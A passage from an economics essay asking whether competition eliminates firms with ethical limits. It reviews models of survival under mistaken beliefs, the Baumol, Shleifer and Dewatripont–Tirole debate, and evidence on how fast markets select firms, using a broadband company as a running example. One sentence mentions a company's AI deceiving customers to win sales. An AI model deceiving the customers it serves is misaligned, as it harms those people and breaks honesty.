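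In this example, Kogan and colleagues assume what the noise trader wants to buy. They then derive a similar result from an investor's mistaken beliefs, in a model where investors spend nothing until a distant final date. A persistent pessimist with logarithmic utility almost certainly loses nearly all their share of wealth long before that date, yet the stock price remains far below what it would be without them. Kogan and colleagues use this result to criticize the 1991 argument by De Long and colleagues, which assumed that noise traders stop affecting prices once they are poor.

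The effect depends on bets about extreme events. An owner who only holds shares in an honest company makes no such bets, so these models give no reason to think that investors with negligible wealth could support its share price.

### Saving enough to recover

Sandroni's result also depends on the assumed preferences. With standard utility functions, people who dislike risk are also reluctant to shift spending from one year to another. Recursive preferences allow these traits to vary separately. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013) shows that investors with wrong beliefs can then survive indefinitely even in complete markets.

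The growth of an investor's wealth equals the return on the portfolio minus the fraction of wealth spent. For two investors, this gives

difference in wealth growth = difference in returns + difference in the fraction saved

where returns are logarithmic, so that volatility counts against them. To see whether an investor survives, Borovička asks what happens when that person is nearly broke and someone else sets the prices. If the poorer investor's wealth then grows faster, it recovers.

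Suppose the economy's growth rate has a standard deviation of two percentage points a year. One investor has correct beliefs, and another overestimates average growth by one percentage point. Both have a relative risk aversion of 5. The table uses the formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on Borovička's work. It shows how much faster the nearly broke investor's wealth grows than the other's, in percentage points a year.

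| Who is nearly broke | From returns | From saving, standard preferences | From saving, recursive preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimist | +0.3 | −2.8 | +1.8 |
| The accurate investor | +3.7 | −1.2 | +0.8 |

With standard preferences, an optimist this averse to risk spends more now because they expect high returns, so their wealth grows 2.5 points a year more slowly than the accurate investor's and eventually vanishes. The recursive preferences in the table make investors more willing to postpone spending (their elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1.5 instead of 0.2). The optimist then saves more, and when they are nearly broke, their wealth grows about two points a year faster than the accurate investor's. The accurate investor also recovers when poor, mainly by avoiding the assets that the optimist has made too expensive, so neither investor's wealth ever vanishes.

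QuantEcon proves that both can survive only if relative risk aversion exceeds the inverse of this elasticity. In the example, risk aversion is 5 and the inverse of the elasticity is 0.67. Borovička points out that economists often choose such values to explain asset prices. This is indirect evidence, since a value that helps a model fit prices may not describe how investors save. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, combines such preferences with limits on borrowing and also finds in simulations that investors with mistaken beliefs survive.

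### How long elimination takes

Even where selection works, it can be slow. Yan gave all investors in a model the same preferences, so that those with wrong beliefs about the economy's growth must eventually vanish. When Yan calibrated the model with realistic figures, the selection process was "excessively slow."

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose stocks return four percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20 points. An investor with logarithmic utility who knows this puts all their wealth into stocks. Another investor believes that the advantage is six points, and so borrows half as much again to buy more. This is a large error, but it costs only

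½ × (2/20)² = 0.005

or half a percentage point of growth a year. If both spend the same fraction of their wealth, the mistaken investor's relative wealth takes about 139 years to halve. After 30 years there is still a 39% chance that the mistaken investor is ahead. Doubling the error cuts the time to halve to about 35 years, because the cost rises with the square of the mistake.

### Owners who know what they are giving up

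Owners who value ethics can have accurate beliefs. The family with the broadband company may know exactly how much money honesty costs it. The relative entropy of its beliefs is then zero, and nobody can take its money by offering it bets at bad odds. Its wealth grows at the rate it earns minus the rate it spends, so how its growth compares with that of other owners depends on the return it accepts and how much it saves.

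If we ignore the farmland and assume that all the family's wealth is in the company, the family earns 4% a year while other owners earn 6%. If everyone spends 3% of their wealth a year, the family's wealth grows by 1% and other owners' by 3%. The family's relative wealth then halves in about 35 years, much like that of a trader who bets once a year on a fair coin and believes it has a 60% chance of landing heads. If the family spends only 1% while the others still spend 3%, it keeps up with them, and if it spends less, it gains on them.

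The family can also spread its money. If a quarter of its wealth is in the company and the rest earns 6%, its overall return is 5.5%, half a percentage point lower than if all of it earned 6%. Its relative wealth then takes about 139 years to halve, as it does for the investor who overestimates stock returns. Wealthy owners who hold an honest company alongside other investments can therefore support it for generations, but the company will lose market share unless the owners put some of their other money into it.

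Thrift can offset only a limited loss of return. If other owners spend 3% of their wealth a year, an owner who spends nothing can offset a loss of at most three percentage points a year. A family with a large income from work could offset a larger loss by adding some of that income to its wealth each year.

The optimists in these models expect high returns, which in some cases leads them to save more. The honest family lacks this advantage because it knows that its company earns only 4%. If its members readily postpone spending when returns are high, a low return will make them spend more now, and their wealth will shrink faster relative to others'. With logarithmic utility, the return does not affect the fraction they save. The family might save more than this suggests if it sees owning an honest company as part of its reward, but only the cash return can pay for new cables.

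The survival index applies to someone who lives forever or a family whose members all want the same things. A family business passes through about five generations in 139 years. Heirs who do not share the founders' principles could sell the company or change how it treats customers, which would end the policy even though the family was still rich.

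## Whether competition removes ethical conduct in particular

In the models so far, an ethical limit matters only because it lowers profit, so a firm that gives up $2 million on principle fares the same as one that loses $2 million through carelessness. Economists who study ethical conduct disagree about whether this is right. William Baumol and Andrei Shleifer argue that competition erodes ethical conduct, while Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue that in many markets the intensity of competition does not affect how ethically a firm behaves.

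### Virtue as a form of waste

Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992), in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*, consider perfectly competitive, contestable markets, which newcomers can enter and leave without losing money. If a firm in such a market invests in a poor neighborhood and charges $1 more to cover the cost, a newcomer can skip the investment, charge 50 cents less and take its customers. The investment is economically no different from waste, so Enke's argument about inefficient firms applies to it. Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, quote Baumol's conclusion that the process which prevents laziness and incompetence also "precludes voluntarism on any significant scale." Firms can still do good when it is profitable, for example because it attracts customers or staff.

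Baumol did not regret this, because he thought that society as a whole should choose its goals. He called the idea that firms should pursue them on their own "a rather frightening proposition." In his view, a responsible company helps to design good regulations and does not lobby to undermine them.

By the same reasoning, firms with market power can act ethically even when doing so reduces their profits. *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition* (2021) applies this point to American companies under pressure to serve customers, employees or the public as well as shareholders. In a competitive market, such a company can only refuse or comply in name. A monopolist has more freedom to comply, so the pressure may work better if competition in the United States has declined, as many accounts suggest.

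Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes how ethical conduct can disappear before any firm fails. Owners value ethical conduct, but it is a normal good, so they buy less of it when their income falls. When rivals cut their costs by unethical means, the market price falls, which lowers the income of owners who have not copied them and makes those owners less willing to pay for ethical conduct.

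Child labor is one of Shleifer's cases. Suppose a workshop sells 20,000 pairs of shoes a year at $20, and a pair costs $15 to make with adult workers or $13 with children. The ower earns $100,000 and could earn $140,000 by hiring children. If competitors hire children and the price falls to $17, the owner earns $40,000 and could earn $80,000. Refusing still costs $40,000 a year, but that is now half of what the owner could earn. If the price falls below $15, the workshop loses money unless it hires children too.

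Corruption spreads in the same way when it lowers costs. An importer who pays a customs officer $2,000 to overlook a $10,000 tariff can undercut honest importers, and neither the importer nor the officer has any reason to report the deal. If the officer instead demands a bribe for a permit the importer is already entitled to, the importer's costs rise, so the importer gains no advantage over honest competitors and has a reason to complain.

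Shleifer doubts that customers will stop this, because most of them want cheaper shoes and do not care who makes them. Protests can sway a company like Nike, whose brand earns it more than a normal profit, but they rarely sway a firm that earns only a normal profit. Shleifer is still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer people pay more for ethical conduct and tend to hold less tribal moral views. However, this growth takes decades, so it does not help a shoemaker who is losing money now.

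### Why the intensity of competition may not matter

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, let each firm choose a price p and a level of ethical conduct a, which customers can observe. Serving one customer costs c(a), which may rise as conduct improves. Customers respond to

net price = p + φ(a)

where φ(a) measures in dollars how much the conduct puts them off. It rises with a when customers gain from bad conduct, like a patient who wants a needless prescription, or when deception makes a product look better than it is. It falls with a when customers prefer ethical firms. The benefit to society per customer is W(a), and α is the value that the firm places on a dollar of this benefit, relative to a dollar of profit.

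Now let the firm improve its conduct by one small step and adjust its price to keep the net price the same. It keeps exactly the same customers. For each of them, the firm values the social benefit at α × W′(a), where the prime marks the change caused by the step. It pays c′(a) in extra costs and gives up φ′(a) in price. The firm stops improving its conduct when these balance:

α × W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

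The number of customers the firm attracts at each net price multiplies every term, so it cancels out. Competition affects the firm only through this number, so its effect cancels out too. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the irrelevance result.

A broadband company with 10,000 customers illustrates this. In a market with little competition, it loses 50 customers if it raises its price by $1. Its most profitable markup is then $200, because at that markup the $10,000 gained from another $1 increase equals the profit lost on the 50 customers who leave. In a more competitive market, the same increase would lose it 250 customers, so its best markup is $40. If the company makes a disclosure that makes its contract seem worth $1 less, and keeps its price the same, it loses either 50 customers worth $200 each or 250 customers worth $40 each. The loss is $10,000 in both markets, because competition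 increases the number of customers who leave but reduces the profit on each. The company therefore makes the disclosure if it values the benefit to customers at more than $1 each, however strong the competition.

This reasoning holds only if the company is consequentialist, meaning it cares about the effects of its conduct in proportion to the number of people affected. It also requires that prices be free to move and that the cost of better conduct be proportional to output.

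The values of the people involved still matter. Workers who accept lower pay at an ethical firm, and investors who accept lower returns, reduce c′(a) and so improve its conduct. Managers' pay also matters, because a manager who receives 10% of the profit gives ethics five times as much weight, relative to money, as the same manager would with 50%.

The result also depends on the assumption, which Shleifer would reject, that an extra dollar is worth the same to an owner at any income. In *Incentives and Ethics* (2019), Dewatripont and Tirole add Shleifer's effect to a model with fixed prices by dividing α by the value of an extra dollar to the owner. The same change to the flexible-price model makes competition matter again. If the shoemaker's income falls from $100,000 to $40,000 and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, the shoemaker behaves as if α had fallen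 by 60%. The effect is strong for an owner who lives off one workshop but negligible for a shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies.

### The excuse that someone else will do it

Firms that sell weapons to dictators or bribe officials often say that if they refused, someone else would do it. This is a serious argument to a consequentialist, because refusing prevents no harm if another firm simply takes the refuser's place. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore allow firms in their model to care about the harm done by the whole industry.

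The excuse does not change conduct in their main model, because a firm that behaves better can also lower its price to keep its customers from moving to a firm that behaves worse. A firm that counts only the harm it directly causes therefore chooses the same conduct as one that also considers what its rivals would do.

Concern about harm across the whole industry affects how hard a firm competes. Suppose two broadband companies have the same costs. Misleading customers makes a contract seem worth $30 more but does each customer $80 of harm. One company cares only about profit, so it misleads its customers. The other values a dollar of prevented harm at 50 cents, so it forgoes $30 per customer to prevent harm it values at $40. It also wants to win customers from its rival, because each one it wins is one fewer person misled. The table shows the result when demand falls in a straight line as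 the price rises.

| Markup if both companies misled customers | Honest company's market share | Honest company's markup | Other company's markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 52% | $63 | $97 |
| $60 | 53% | $23 | $57 |
| $40 | 54% | $3 | $37 |

The honest company behaves equally well in all three markets, as the irrelevance result predicts, and has slightly more customers than its rival. But in the most competitive market its profit is about a ninth of its rival's. If both companies grow by reinvesting their profits, the rival can expand much faster. The irrelevance result concerns what a firm chooses to do, so market selection may still work against a firm whose conduct never changes.

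### When ethical firms cannot cover their costs

If the markup in the first column falls below about $37, the honest company can't prevent all the harm it would like to without selling below cost. Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception for such cases, in which a firm much more ethical than its rivals may be unable to lower its price enough to make up for its scruples. A nonprofit is in this position from the start because it already sets its price at cost.

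In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, firms that do not maximize profit behave more ethically than their profit-seeking rivals, but only while competition is moderate. If customers are drawn to unethical conduct and become ever more willing to switch firms, every firm's conduct approaches that of the least ethical profit-seeking firm. A single profit-seeking newcomer can also worsen conduct in an industry of nonprofits that had been behaving in a socially optimal way. Dewatripont and Tirole suggest shielding nonprofits from such rivals, which they prefer to weakening competition in general.

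Ponthière and Stevens consider this exception so important that it makes the main result somewhat irrelevant to real economies. They attack the assumption that the firm's price is still free to fall, and add a requirement that every firm break even. The condition for the firm's conduct becomes

α × W′(a) / (1 + γ) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

where γ is zero for a firm with profit to spare and rises as breaking even becomes harder. In their example, customers pay extra for good conduct, one firm cares only about profit, and the other cares about society as well. The first always chooses a conduct level of 1. The second chooses 1.75 as long as the markup that two identical firms would earn is at least 5.28. At markups of 3, 1 and 0.1, its level falls to 1.57, 1.34 and 1.11. Competition thus removes the part of its good conduct that customers do not pay for, much as Baumol predicted, and leaves the rest.

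Both papers set aside owners who subsidize an ethical firm, like the family with the farmland.

### What customers know and what they pay for

Ethical conduct that customers pay for is safe from competition only if their purchases reflect their values. Ponthière and Stevens doubt this as well. Someone who strongly objects to cramped cages may still buy the cheapest eggs, perhaps because everyone else does or because shopping draws attention to prices. They multiply φ(a) by a fraction β, the part of people's moral concern that affects what they buy. If people would, on reflection, pay $10 more for good conduct and β is 0.4, a firm can charge only $4 more for it. Competition still has no effect on a firm that covers its costs, but the firm behaves less ethically than its customers would want.

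Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, a working paper from the University of Namur, attack the assumption that customers can observe what each firm does. They suppose that people know only how an industry behaves on average, as when Volkswagen's emissions scandal damaged the reputation of other carmakers. In an industry of n firms, one firm's improvement raises the average by only 1/n as much, and the benefit goes to all of them:

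α × W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)/n

If customers would pay $10 more for contracts from an honest industry, a monopolist that becomes honest can raise its price by $10. If one of ten equal firms becomes honest, it can raise its price by only $1, and its nine rivals can do the same without changing their conduct. Conduct therefore worsens as the number of competitors grows. In one of Baland and Ferroni's examples, with α set to 1 and customers paying 2 for each unit of average conduct, a monopolist chooses a level of 2.3, each of two firms chooses 1.4, and each of ten firms chooses 0.77. However many firms there are, the level stays above 0.62, the level a firm would choose for ethical reasons alone.

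Competition instead improves conduct when one firm's misconduct attracts customers to the whole industry. The firm gains only a fraction of the extra sales, so it has less reason to misbehave when it has more competitors. This does not apply to the broadband company, because its sales staff or AI deceive each customer directly and the company alone gains the sale.

Dewatripont and Tirole consider customers who learn about a firm's conduct only with some probability, for instance through a scandal. The reward for good conduct shrinks in proportion to that probability, but competition still has no effect on conduct as long as the probability stays the same. Baland and Ferroni argue that the probability falls as the number of firms grows. Fair-trade labels and similar certificates can help because they let customers reward a particular firm. It can also help if firms own shares in one another,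 because each then recovers part of the benefit that its good conduct brings to the others.

### Prices that cannot fall

Competition harms ethical conduct most when firms cannot compete on price. In Dewatripont and Tirole's 2019 paper, this happens when a regulator, insurer or franchisor sets the price, as in many medical markets. If conduct that is good for society puts customers off, firms that cannot cut prices can attract more of them only by behaving worse.

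Return to the broadband company with 10,000 customers, and suppose a regulator keeps its markup at $200. In the sleepy market, the disclosure that makes a contract seem worth $1 less still costs $10,000. In the competitive market, the company again loses 250 customers, but each is still worth $200, so the cost rises to $50,000. The company now makes the disclosure only if it values the benefit at more than $5 per customer. In general, fixed prices change the condition for conduct to

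α × W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a) × η × L

Here η is the percentage of customers a firm loses when its price rises by 1%, and L is the markup as a fraction of the price. A firm that can choose its price sets it so that η × L equals one. With a fixed price, η × L rises with competition. It usually also rises with the price, because a higher price makes each customer more profitable. The less ethical of two firms also ends up with more customers, the opposite of the result in the table.

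The excuse that someone else will do it is also stronger here. Suppose two doctors each earn a fixed fee of $60 per patient. Patients choose whichever doctor prescribes opioids more freely, and split evenly if there is no difference. If both doctors are strict, either could earn an extra $30 for every patient in the market by becoming lax and taking all the patients. She stays strict if she values the harm to each patient at more than $30. But if both are lax, a doctor who becomes strict loses all her patients to the other and protects nobody, so two doctors who both care about their patients can remain lax indefinitely.

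Free apps face a similar constraint. Their makers earn so much from advertising and data that they might be willing to pay people to use the apps, but bots would collect the money. The price therefore stays at zero, and companies compete in other ways, such as by making users feel that their privacy is better protected than it is.

Competition can also encourage ethical conduct when prices are fixed. If customers prefer ethical firms and no firm can offer a discount, firms compete by behaving better.

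### What decides between the two positions

Whether competition erodes ethical conduct depends first on whether customers can see how a particular firm behaves and will pay for good behavior. If customers recognize an honest broadband company and pay $30 more for its contracts, honesty that costs the company $30 per customer is as profitable as deception, and even Baumol would expect it to last. If customers would pay more for honesty but know only the industry's overall reputation, a firm's reward for honesty shrinks with every new competitor.

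If customers will not pay more for ethical conduct, the company bears the cost, and the effect of competition depends on whether prices can adjust. If they can, and the company has profit to spare, stronger competition gives it no extra reason to deceive people, unless its owners care more about money as they grow poorer. If a regulator fixes the price, or the company is already selling at cost, competition pushes it toward the conduct of its least ethical rivals.

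The outcome also depends on whether a firm weighs consequences or follows fixed rules. In a variant of the model by Dewatripont and Tirole, a firm values doing the right thing for its own sake, regardless of how many customers that affects. Suppose a company has a rule against misleading customers, which costs $30 per customer each year, and its owners would pay up to $300,000 a year to be able to say that it never misleads anyone. They would keep the rule with 8,000 customers, when it costs $240,000, but drop it with 12,000, when it costs $360,000. New rivals that take some of its customers would therefore make the company more likely to keep the rule. Breaking up a cartel would have the opposite effect if each firm sold more at the lower price.

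A company that adopts a fixed rule never to mislead customers may drop it when its consequences become too costly, but while the rule is in force, the company cannot become slightly less honest each time competition increases. If the owners treat the rule as absolute, competition can end the honest conduct only by eliminating the company. In the example with two broadband companies, suppose the honest one keeps its rule and sells at cost once its markup has disappeared. It still has about 38% of the customers when two misleading companies would each earn a markup of $20. When they would each earn $10, it has no customers unless its owners pay for it to sell below cost.

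## How fast do markets select among real firms?

An honest broadband company that earns less than its rival loses market share as a result only if profits determine which firms grow and which close. Economists have tried to measure how strongly profits affect growth and survival, using records of thousands of firms, mostly manufacturers. They have generally found a weaker link than theories of market selection assume.

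### How much inefficiency competition leaves in place

If competition removed inefficient producers quickly, the remaining producers in each industry would be about equally efficient. Chad Syverson compared American manufacturing plants within narrowly defined industries by total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. A plant can therefore stay open, at least for a while, when it needs almost twice the inputs of an efficient competitor to make the same output. A 2% cost increase from an ethical limit is small compared with these differences.

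In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues studied Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees between 1989 and 2004. In 1991, an Italian firm at the 95th percentile of its industry produced 2.8 to 6.0 times as much per employee as one at the 5th, depending on the industry. By 2004 the range was 3.3 to 8.6, so 13 years of competition had not narrowed the gaps.

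Differences in profit also last. On average, a firm whose profit margin differed from the norm kept 94% of that difference a year later in Italy and 97% in France. At those rates, half of the difference remains after 11 years in Italy and 23 in France. Differences in growth fade much faster, with only 17% to 19% remaining after a year.

Selection also works better in some countries than in others. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated in 2009 that China could manufacture 30% to 50% more, and India 40% to 60% more, if capital and labor were distributed among their plants as efficiently as in the United States. Rotemberg and White (2021) note that many economists, themselves included, have used such findings to help explain why some countries are more productive than others. But errors in the data can exaggerate the gaps, because a plant that misreports its sales looks unusually efficient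 or wasteful.

Fontanelli takes the size and persistence of productivity gaps as evidence that real markets fail to select the best existing firms, but wide gaps are also compatible with strong selection if new firms keep arriving with bad methods or innovators keep pulling ahead. Lucia Foster and others reported in 2021 that after many new firms enter an American industry over three years, productivity differences widen and productivity growth slows for the next three years. In the three years after that, the differences narrow and growth picks up. This fits with competition taking several years to separate good newcomers from bad ones.

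### Which firms close

A plant's survival depends on its profit, and efficiency is only one source of profit. Suppose one concrete plant makes a cubic yard for $90 and sells it for $100. Another spends $95 per yard but can charge $108 because it is closer to the building sites. If a slump lowers both prices by $12, the more efficient plant loses $2 on each yard and the other still makes $1.

Most studies cannot separate these two advantages, because they measure a plant's output by its revenue. The second concrete plant earns more revenue per dollar of cost, so it would appear more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), avoided this problem by studying products such as concrete, white bread and ice, for which they had data on quantities and prices. Physically efficient plants tended to charge less, so revenue figures partly hid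 their efficiency. Earlier work had therefore understated the effects of both efficiency and demand on survival, and demand had the larger effect.

A firm with higher costs, such as the shoemaker who refuses to hire children, can thus survive if people want its product enough.

Among new businesses, profit may hardly affect survival. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed a representative sample of independent American businesses founded in 2004 for their first eight years. Those with higher labor productivity were more likely to survive, though productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in exit. Profitability had no significant effect, possibly because some young businesses lose money because they are investing, while some owners close profitable ones to take better jobs.

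Over longer periods, the profits of surviving companies seem to converge. In *Survival and the Ergodicity of Corporate Profitability* (2022), Philipp Mundt, Simone Alfarano and Mishael Milaković could not reject the hypothesis that surviving companies are equally profitable on average in the long run. This is compatible with the persistence in the Italian and French data, because a difference that halves every 11 years has almost vanished after 50 years.

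If the hypothesis is right, a company cannot survive forever while earning less than others. One with a costly ethical limit would eventually have to find an offsetting advantage, drop the limit or disappear. But the evidence cannot rule out small lasting differences. Suppose a company's return on capital varies from year to year with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. Even if the years are independent, its average over 30 years has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so if the limit lowered its return by two points, the effect would be hard to distinguish from bad luck.

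### Do more profitable firms grow faster?

Bottazzi and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on pass-through. They measured profitability as gross operating margin, the percentage of sales revenue left after paying for materials, services and labor. For each industry, they then estimated how many percentage points of yearly sales growth accompany one extra point of margin. One set of estimates used margin and growth from the same year, and another used averages of both over four or five years.

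| Growth per point of margin | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Same year, median industry | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Multi-year averages, median industry | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Multi-year averages, middle half of industries | 0.08 to 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Industries with a negative multi-year estimate | 8 of 42 | 4 of 32 |

The multi-year figures are the better guide to market selection. A firm that wins a large order this year sells more and spreads its fixed costs over more units, so its margin and its growth rise together even if profit does not cause growth. In *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* (2007), Alex Coad tried to separate cause from effect by tracking 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Past profits raised the growth of sales and employment but lowered the growth of value added. Growth had a strong effect on profits. In *Exploring the processes of firm growth* (2010),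 Coad describes a typical sequence in which employment grows first, then sales, then profits, with little further growth after profits rise.

Pass-through concerns return on capital, but the estimates in the table use the margin on sales, so they need converting. If a firm sells $1.50 of goods a year for every dollar of capital, one point of margin equals 1.5 points of return, and the multi-year medians imply a pass-through of about 0.21 in Italy and 0.30 in France. With sales of $1 per dollar of capital, they imply 0.31 and 0.45, and with sales of $2, about half those values.

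True pass-through could be lower than this. The estimates compare each firm with itself in other periods, so they describe how growth changes when a firm's margin rises or falls. But an ethical limit that a firm keeps for decades lowers its margin permanently. When Bottazzi and colleagues compared different firms in the same year, growth was about the same at every level of profitability.

That comparison also has problems. Gross margins do not subtract the cost of machinery, so a firm with expensive equipment can have a high margin and an ordinary return. A company with a famous brand in a shrinking market may also be profitable but have no reason to expand. A firm that differed from its rivals only in being honest might therefore fall behind even though growth and profit seem unrelated across the industry.

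Bottazzi and colleagues base their conclusion that selection is weak mainly on their finding that profitability explains only about 5% of the variation in growth in most industries. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri cite a similar figure for Chinese manufacturers. But a small share of the variation does not by itself imply that extra margin adds little to growth. Suppose each point of margin adds 0.4 points of annual growth, and the standard deviation is 10 points for margins and 25 for growth rates. Margins then explain (0.4 × 10/25)², or less than 3%, of the variation in growth. For a single firm, luck and other factors outweigh the effect of margins. Across thousands of honest firms, luck averages out, so if honesty lowers their margins by two points, they grow on average 0.8 points a year more slowly than other firms.

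Another test measures how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from efficient firms gaining market share. Like Price's equation, it separates changes within firms from changes in their shares. With shares measured by sales, Bottazzi and colleagues attribute 89% of French productivity growth to improvements within firms and 12% to shifts in share between them. In Italy, these shifts reduced productivity growth. The figures vary greatly between industries and exclude firms that opened or closed.

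*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2013) finds a similarly weak link between productivity and growth in the United States and several European countries. Selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms. Among the American businesses founded in 2004, it was also stronger in services, in low-technology industries and in less concentrated markets. Broadband is a service, but a market with two providers is highly concentrated, so it is unclear from these results whether selection there would be faster or slower than average.

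### Why so little profit turns into growth

Owners take much of the profit out of their firms. If two companies earn 10% and 8% on their capital and each reinvests 40% of its profit, their capital grows by 4% and 3.2%. The 2-point gap in profit rates becomes a 0.8-point gap in growth rates, a pass-through of 0.4.

Borrowing can instead raise pass-through. Suppose both companies reinvest everything and match each dollar of their own with a dollar borrowed at 5%. The first then earns 15% on the owners' money and the second 11%. If each keeps borrowing in the same proportion, their capital grows at those rates, so a two-point difference in return becomes a four-point difference in growth. Pass-through can therefore exceed one when lenders treat both firms alike and all profits stay in the business. The low estimates suggest that few firms expand this way. Outside finance can also weaken the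 link between profit and growth, as when a less profitable firm with good prospects raises more money than a profitable one with nowhere to expand.

Expansion takes time and money. A bakery with an extra $100,000 of profit cannot add a tenth of an oven line, so it may save for years and then grow by half at once. Edith Penrose argued that a shortage of experienced managers also limits growth, because they have to train new ones. Coad found that growth raised profits on average, which counts against this as the main explanation. However, the firms that expanded may have been those that could do so cheaply.

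Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley reported in 2011 that most founders of small American businesses did not plan for them to grow large. A plumber who earns twice as much as the other plumbers in town may prefer working fewer hours to expanding, which leaves plenty of customers for the less profitable plumbers.

Finally, firms classified in the same industry may not compete with each other. Bottazzi and colleagues give the example of Ferrari and Fiat, which sell cars to different people and have different room to grow. Fiat grew by buying Ferrari, but the purchase had little to do with which firm was more productive. They also suggest that firms of very different efficiency can coexist because customers are poorly informed and managers are content with adequate results.

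### Whether selection has slowed

In the United States, less profitable firms may face weaker pressure now than they did a few decades ago. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and two coauthors reported in 2020 that changes in businesses' productivity had become larger but that businesses responded to them less. Plants added fewer workers when their productivity rose, and cut fewer when it fell, than similar plants did in the 1980s.

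The evidence on entry is clearer than the evidence on exit. New firms as a share of all American firms fell by almost half between 1978 and 2011, while the share of firms that closed each year changed much less. Applications to start businesses rose sharply from 2020, so the decline in entry may have partly reversed. When fewer firms enter, an industry has fewer founders who are willing to undercut its ethical standards or who set out to raise them.

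### When selection is fast

Markets sometimes move output toward better producers within a few years, especially after a large policy change. The breakup of AT&T in 1984 opened the American market for telephone equipment, and Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes found that most of the resulting productivity growth came from capital moving to more productive plants.

Between 1974 and 1979, Chile cut its tariffs from an average of more than 100% to a nearly uniform 10%. Nina Pavcnik (2002) followed Chilean plants with at least ten workers from 1979 to 1986. Manufacturing productivity rose by 19% over that period. About 6.6 points of this came from improvements within plants and about 12.7 from output moving to more productive plants. Productivity rose by 32% in industries that competed with imports but by only 6% in those that traded little. Chile also had a severe recession in 1982 and 1983, but the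 recession alone would not explain the gap between these industries.

About 35% of the factories open in 1979 had closed by 1986, or 6% a year, which is not unusual. Those that closed were about 8% less productive than the survivors. Much of the productivity gain came from shifts in output among factories.

Even this rate of selection would have removed a small disadvantage slowly. The movement of output added about 1.8% a year to average productivity. By Price's equation, this equals the covariance between productivity and growth. If growth rises in proportion to the logarithm of productivity, the covariance is

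extra growth per unit of log productivity × variance of log productivity

Suppose productivity varied as much among Chilean plants as among the American plants Syverson studied, where the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25. A plant 10% more productive than average would have to grow about 2.8 points a year faster, counting the risk of closure as negative growth. A group of plants whose ethical limits raised their costs by 2% would grow about 0.6 points a year more slowly than otherwise similar competitors. At that rate, the group's market share would take almost 400 years to fall from half to a tenth. Chile's productivity rose quickly because some plants were so much less productive than others.

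Recessions select less reliably for productive firms. Foster, Cheryl Grim and Haltiwanger found that jobs moved to more productive American plants faster than usual in the recessions of the early 1980s, but that this effect was much weaker in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Klein reported that some relatively efficient firms closed during Japan's banking crisis.

Strong competition can also change how firms operate before it eliminates them. In the early 1980s, cheap Brazilian ore threatened iron mines around the Great Lakes. Output per worker at these mines had barely changed for years, then doubled within a few. James Schmitz (2005) traced most of the increase to new work practices at mines that stayed open, such as letting workers do repairs outside their own trade. A mine could have abandoned a costly ethical rule just as quickly, and that change would not have shown up in a study of which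 mines closed.

### A range for pass-through and exit rates

For established and profitable firms, a pass-through of about 0.25 is a reasonable central estimate, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The central estimate lies between the Italian and French multi-year medians after conversion to return on capital. The low end allows for the flat relation between profit and growth across firms, and the high end allows for industries where customers switch easily and profitable firms want to expand. The range is based mainly on data from manufacturing in two countries before 2005, and individual industries can fall outside it.

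The table shows how long a group of constrained firms would take to fall from a half to a tenth of the market if their policies never changed and they closed no more often than other firms.

| Pass-through | Cost of restraint 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,200 years | 1,100 years | 440 years |
| 0.25 | 880 years | 440 years | 180 years |
| 0.5 | 440 years | 220 years | 90 years |

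A reasonable estimate is that 5% to 10% of established firms exit each year, and 10% to 15% of firms in their first five years. Bottazzi and colleagues cite evidence that about half of new firms exit within five years, which is equivalent to about 13% a year. The half-life that Daepp and colleagues found for listed North American companies implies that about 7% exit each year, or about 0.5% counting only bankruptcy and liquidation.

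Estimates of pass-through cover only firms that stay open, so any difference in exit rates between constrained and unconstrained firms adds to the growth gap. Suppose restraint lowers returns by two percentage points and pass-through is 0.25, so surviving constrained firms grow half a point a year more slowly. If restraint also raises their yearly exit rate from 7% to 7.5%, and the firms that close are of average size, the gap doubles to one point and the 440 years become 220. The extra exits affect market share less if the firms that close are mostly small. Most studies could miss a half-point increase in the exit rate.

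## What happened to firms that gave up profit for a preference?

The estimates of pass-through and exit rates cover differences in profit from any source, including luck and bad management. Firms that knowingly give up profit could fare differently, because their owners expect the cost and can plan for it. The case economists have studied longest is employers who discriminate in hiring.

The comparison between discrimination and ethical limits covers only their effect on profit. Refusing to hire women or refusing to deceive customers lowers a firm's profit if it rules out a profitable action. But the first refusal harms people while the second protects them, and laws, customers and staff may respond to them in opposite ways, so the findings about firms that discriminate apply only partly to firms with ethical limits.

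### Discrimination as a cost to the employer

Gary Becker published the standard model of employer discrimination in 1957. As *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) summarizes it, some employers have a taste for discrimination and give up profit to hire the people they prefer, but in the long run competition drives discrimination out of the market.

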